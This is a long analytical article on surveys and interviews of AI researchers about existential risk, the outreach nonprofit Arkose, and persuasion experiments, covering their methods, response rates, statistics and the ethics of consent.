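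The two largest surveys produced results on extinction that look different but are compatible. AI Impacts had answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023, about 15% of those it contacted, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. A researcher could put the chance of disaster at 5% and still worry most about criminals using AI.

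The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues put another 4% in a separate category for alignment and control, and some of those people may have had a catastrophe in mind. The survey's main coder acknowledges in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Gates had the same problem tagging 97 interviews, and a sample of thousands doesn't solve it.

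Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. AI Impacts replies that the guesses are unreliable as forecasts but do disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. That seems right, especially since respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same 5% median as everyone else.

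AI Impacts criticises O'Donovan and colleagues' survey for its low response rate. The reported rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysed responses came from about 4.3% of the people invited. The criticism is fair, and it applies at least as strongly to Gates's interviews.

Survey answers also depend on wording. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about AI that could do most human jobs or about the full automation of labour. AI Impacts can detect such effects because it randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question. An interviewer can't easily measure how much the wording changed the answers.

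| Study | People | Share of those invited | What it is best placed to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, interviews | 97 | usually under 5%, from memory | why researchers outside the safety field accept or reject two arguments |
| Field and colleagues, interviews | 25 | 14% | how people who know the subject expect automated AI research to develop |
| Field, survey | 111 | about 10% | which objections are common and which go together |
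| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | 2,778 | 15% | what probabilities researchers give, and how much wording changes them |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, survey | 4,260 | 4.3% | what researchers worry about most when nobody suggests an answer |

These figures are not recent by the standards of AI. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Gates's 2022 interviews had no standard question about slowing AI development, so they can't show how far opinion has moved.

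## Did the interviews change minds or bring people into safety work?

About half of the interviewees who answered a follow-up email said that talking to Gates had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a high figure for one call with a stranger, but it is self-reported, and Gates had no comparison group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed.

### What the interviewees reported

In the later interviews, Gates asked people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation. In the July 2022 email about sharing transcripts, sent five to six months after the interviews, Gates also asked whether the interview had a lasting effect on people's beliefs and whether it had caused them to do anything new in their work.

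| Question | Yes | Share | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind about something in the interview | 24 of 58 | 41% | 30–54% |
| Lasting effect on beliefs | 42 of 82 | 51% | 40–62% |
| New action at work | 12 of 82 | 15% | 9–24% |

The intervals account only for chance. The first percentage is too high because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. The 24 who said yes are only a quarter of the 97 interviewees.

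People who said they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (rho = 0.49, n = 50, p = 0.0004). This result holds up better than most of the project's correlations. The nine main variables form 36 pairs, so the strict correction for multiple comparisons gives a threshold of about 0.0014, well above this p-value. Gates concluded that an interviewer can learn something by asking people whether they have changed their minds. Little else predicted whether the interview would affect them, and neither their expectations about AGI nor their opinions of the two arguments did.

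But participants gave both answers about the same conversation to the person who had led it. Someone who gave a generous answer in February may have done so again in July. Seven of the 19 people who had said they hadn't changed their minds still reported a lasting effect, so the two questions can't have meant the same thing to everyone.

The email also had no question about what the effect was, so the 42 people who reported one shouldn't be counted as converts. A researcher would answer yes whether they now took the risk more seriously or had found a better reason to dismiss it. Among people who had accepted the alignment argument at some point, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. With groups this small, chance could easily produce that gap. Some of those who accepted the argument also had little left to learn, and none of the three interviewees already working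 on alignment reported a lasting effect.

Other events may also have contributed. PaLM and Gato came out between the interviews and the email, and researchers who became more impressed by AI that spring may have partly attributed this to Gates. Gates found the optional comments reassuring because many suggested a meaningful effect on beliefs, but acknowledged that it was hard to know what the effects or the new actions had been.

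### Interest without action

Almost all of the 13 people interested in working on alignment attached conditions. They needed to learn more about the problem first, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive to take it up. People who weren't interested often said the problem wasn't theirs to solve, because they had other priorities and skills. Others wanted to see examples in current systems, or felt too far from the forefront of such research to be useful.

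None of the 13 later reported a new action at work, though only 11 of them answered the follow-up. At the overall rate of 15%, one or two of those 11 would be expected to report an action, and chance alone would produce none about one time in six. Of the 12 people who did report an action, seven had said no to alignment research and five had given no answer that Gates could classify. Stated interest was evidently a poor guide to who would act, but the numbers are too small to show that interested people are *less* likely to act. The actions may also have been modest. Gates pointed out that someone could get a colleague involved without changing their own research.

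Almost all of the 12 had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. This is consistent with a first conversation having the most effect on people who are new to the subject, but the correlation is weak (rho = -0.24) and would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Gates suspected that interviewees had misunderstood the question and may have been considering whether they had enough freedom to add an alignment project, as they understood alignment, to their existing research. Gates inferred that outreach should offer concrete problems close to a researcher's current work, not just general philosophical ideas. This fits the reasons people gave. But "I'd need a specific problem" is also a polite way to decline, and the only way to find out who meant it is to offer them a specific problem.

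### Which introductions researchers liked

In December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns published *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a small test of introductory material. Twenty-eight researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences rated eight texts and talks on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were.

Participants preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers. Their favourite was *More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, followed by Gates's talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to language researchers. They least liked Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI, both popular among effective altruists. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and complained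 about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

The exact ranking isn't reliable. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 out of 7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and a reader roughly calculated that chance would often produce a gap that size (p = 0.29). Participants knew who had made each item, which may have raised the rating of Gates's talk, since Gates was one of the people running the study. They also received the items in the same order, so an early item could have affected their opinion of later ones.

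A more serious problem, which one reader raised, is that some of the better-liked pieces say less about extinction, and the two least popular may be the most direct about it. Gentler introductions might persuade more people, but those people might then work on problems that matter less for preventing a catastrophe. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, wanted to ask participants how much each piece had changed their minds, and suspected that researchers were objecting to the content and not just the presentation. The pilot can't settle this because it didn't measure participants' beliefs before and after reading the pieces.

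A third reader thought the study assumed that the arguments were correct and only their framing needed work. Gates replied that disagreement was unsurprising because AI researchers and effective altruists have different goals, and that a selfish person might rationally keep working on AI even if the risk were high. This could explain why researchers choose different work, but not why so many of the 2022 interviewees thought the arguments were invalid.

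### Arkose

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-on-one calls with experienced machine-learning professionals to interest them in safety research. Victoria Brook took over as its director in 2024. The calls put Gates's inference into practice. The caller introduced the risks, discussed research related to the person's own expertise, then suggested jobs, funding or an expert to talk to. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 people. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of people had only one.

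Arkose invited 200 to 500 professionals a week by email, and only 2.3% responded overall. In an earlier funding appeal, Arkose reported that the response rate had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after the change of director. It said the likely causes were that the team had already written to the most promising people on its list and that Brook, who worked on British time, could offer Americans only morning calls.

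Only 52% of callers gave feedback straight after their first call, and 78% of those said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. The share among all callers could be anywhere from about 41%, if none of the others would have said the same, to 89%, if all of them would have. It is probably below 78%, since people who found a call useful have more reason to give feedback.

The answers were also predictions, since the form asked how much people thought the call would change their involvement, according to Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*. Of the first 86 to answer, 62% expected to speed up by no more than three months, 14% expected to gain three to twelve months, and three people reported a significant change of direction. Most of the reported benefit was therefore a small gain in time, and much of it may have gone to people already on their way into the field.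 About four in ten calls came from referrals and other sources, and Arkose said these callers were generally more familiar with AI safety. Even among the people it had emailed directly, Arkose judged that only 46% had no prior knowledge of AI safety.

There is less evidence about what people went on to do. After 223 calls, Arkose had 12 replies to a form it sent six months after each call. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate a rate, and 223 is the wrong denominator because some of the calls were too recent for a six-month reply. Arkose later published a graph of six-month results but withheld specific successes, citing privacy.

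Arkose closed because it ran out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it $683,000 in mid-2023, which Arkose expected to last until May or June 2025. Arkose estimated that continuing would cost around $1,000 per call, or roughly $2,400 for each person who confirmed that a call had sped them up. In an appeal shortly before closing, it wrote that several funders had said it was close to meeting their standard for funding. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and got little or no feedback.

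Only the funders know for certain why they declined. When asked, Arkose guessed that they might have worried that poor outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. Arkose had earlier listed ways the project could fail, which suggest other possible reasons. There might have been too few people to contact, the project might have expected too much from one call, or the field might not have been short of researchers. The closure shows that funders preferred to spend their money elsewhere, which is weak evidence about whether the calls worked.

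### What a comparison group adds

Gates and Arkose both asked people whether a conversation had affected them. A better method is to ask people what they believe before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of doing this with a Harvard audience in March 2026, at an event held by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, who also ran the survey. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes on the case that AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

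About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 gave the same answer both times. Because most answers didn't change, the median's move from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range makes the change look larger than it was.

Unlike Gates's follow-up, these results show an overall shift in one direction, with estimates rising on average. They also support the idea that newcomers are easier to influence. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, whereas none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. But Kestin and Soares surveyed people minutes after the event and never again, so the change might not have lasted. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if they were less impressed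 than those who stayed for the second, the average rise is too high. Soares was also the speaker as well as an author of the study. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from social pressure in the room.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) solved most of these problems in a study of prejudice against transgender people. They recruited 1,825 voters in Miami for what looked like an unrelated online survey. They then randomly assigned households to a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. Canvassers visited both groups, and 501 people came to the door.

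The placebo conversation made the comparison fair because both groups consisted of people who had opened the door to a stranger, and such people may differ from those who don't. The later surveys also included dozens of questions on other topics, so respondents had little reason to connect them with the visit or try to please the canvasser.

The conversations lasted about ten minutes. They raised people's warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the treatment group was still more accepting three months later. Its support for an anti-discrimination law also stayed higher after everyone had watched an advertisement attacking such laws. So a short talk with a stranger can have a lasting effect, which makes the reports of Gates's interviewees more believable but doesn't confirm them, because the canvassers were using a different method to try to change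 a different kind of attitude.

The way a conversation is conducted may matter a great deal. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three more trials. In the first, canvassers who used only arguments had no detectable effect on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters, attitudes improved for at least four months. The improvement was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. A study would need roughly 2,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

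Gates's interviews relied mainly on arguments. These could still have worked, because most of the 2022 interviewees had barely thought about alignment, whereas opinions about immigration are often long-held and tied to people's identity. But the written warnings in Field's survey also had little effect. A conversation may work better than a page of text, though no trial has compared the two with AI researchers.

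### Rapport and consent

Gates believed that the interviewer's manner matters as well as the arguments. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between therapist and client affects how open the client is to change. Gates thought that established researchers have more developed views than students and that changing their minds takes more of a dialogue. Gates credited some of the interviews' success to being friendly, knowing the subject and having a position at Stanford.

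A later experiment supports only part of this. In *Listen for a change?*, trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 Americans. The experiment separately randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether they listened well. Good listening gave people a better opinion of the canvasser, but the story persuaded them just as much without it, including five weeks later. An interviewee may therefore like the interviewer without being persuaded. Friendliness may still keep a busy researcher on a call for an hour, and the experiment didn't test Gates's other advantages, expertise and status.

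Building rapport to change minds also raises an ethical problem when people have signed up for a study of their opinions. Gates's invitation didn't mention AI safety, and Gates then presented and defended arguments for worrying about AI. Under the 2020 code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), members promise not to misrepresent the purpose of their research or to present activities such as fundraising or political campaigning as research. AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026) contains the same rule.

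The interviews were real research. A university ethics board reviewed the larger study, and Gates published the results along with most of the transcripts. The email invitation listed the risks of AI as a topic but didn't mention AI safety. Leaving it out made the sample less biased, but it also meant that researchers who would have refused a conversation meant partly to persuade them didn't know they were agreeing to one.

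Broockman and Kalla kept their survey separate from the canvassing. They hid the connection from survey respondents, but the canvassers told voters at the door which organisation they came from. Arkose also avoided the problem, because it offered calls about AI safety and didn't present them as a study. An interviewer who needs a neutral invitation can still explain the outreach aim at the end of the call and then let people withdraw their answers.
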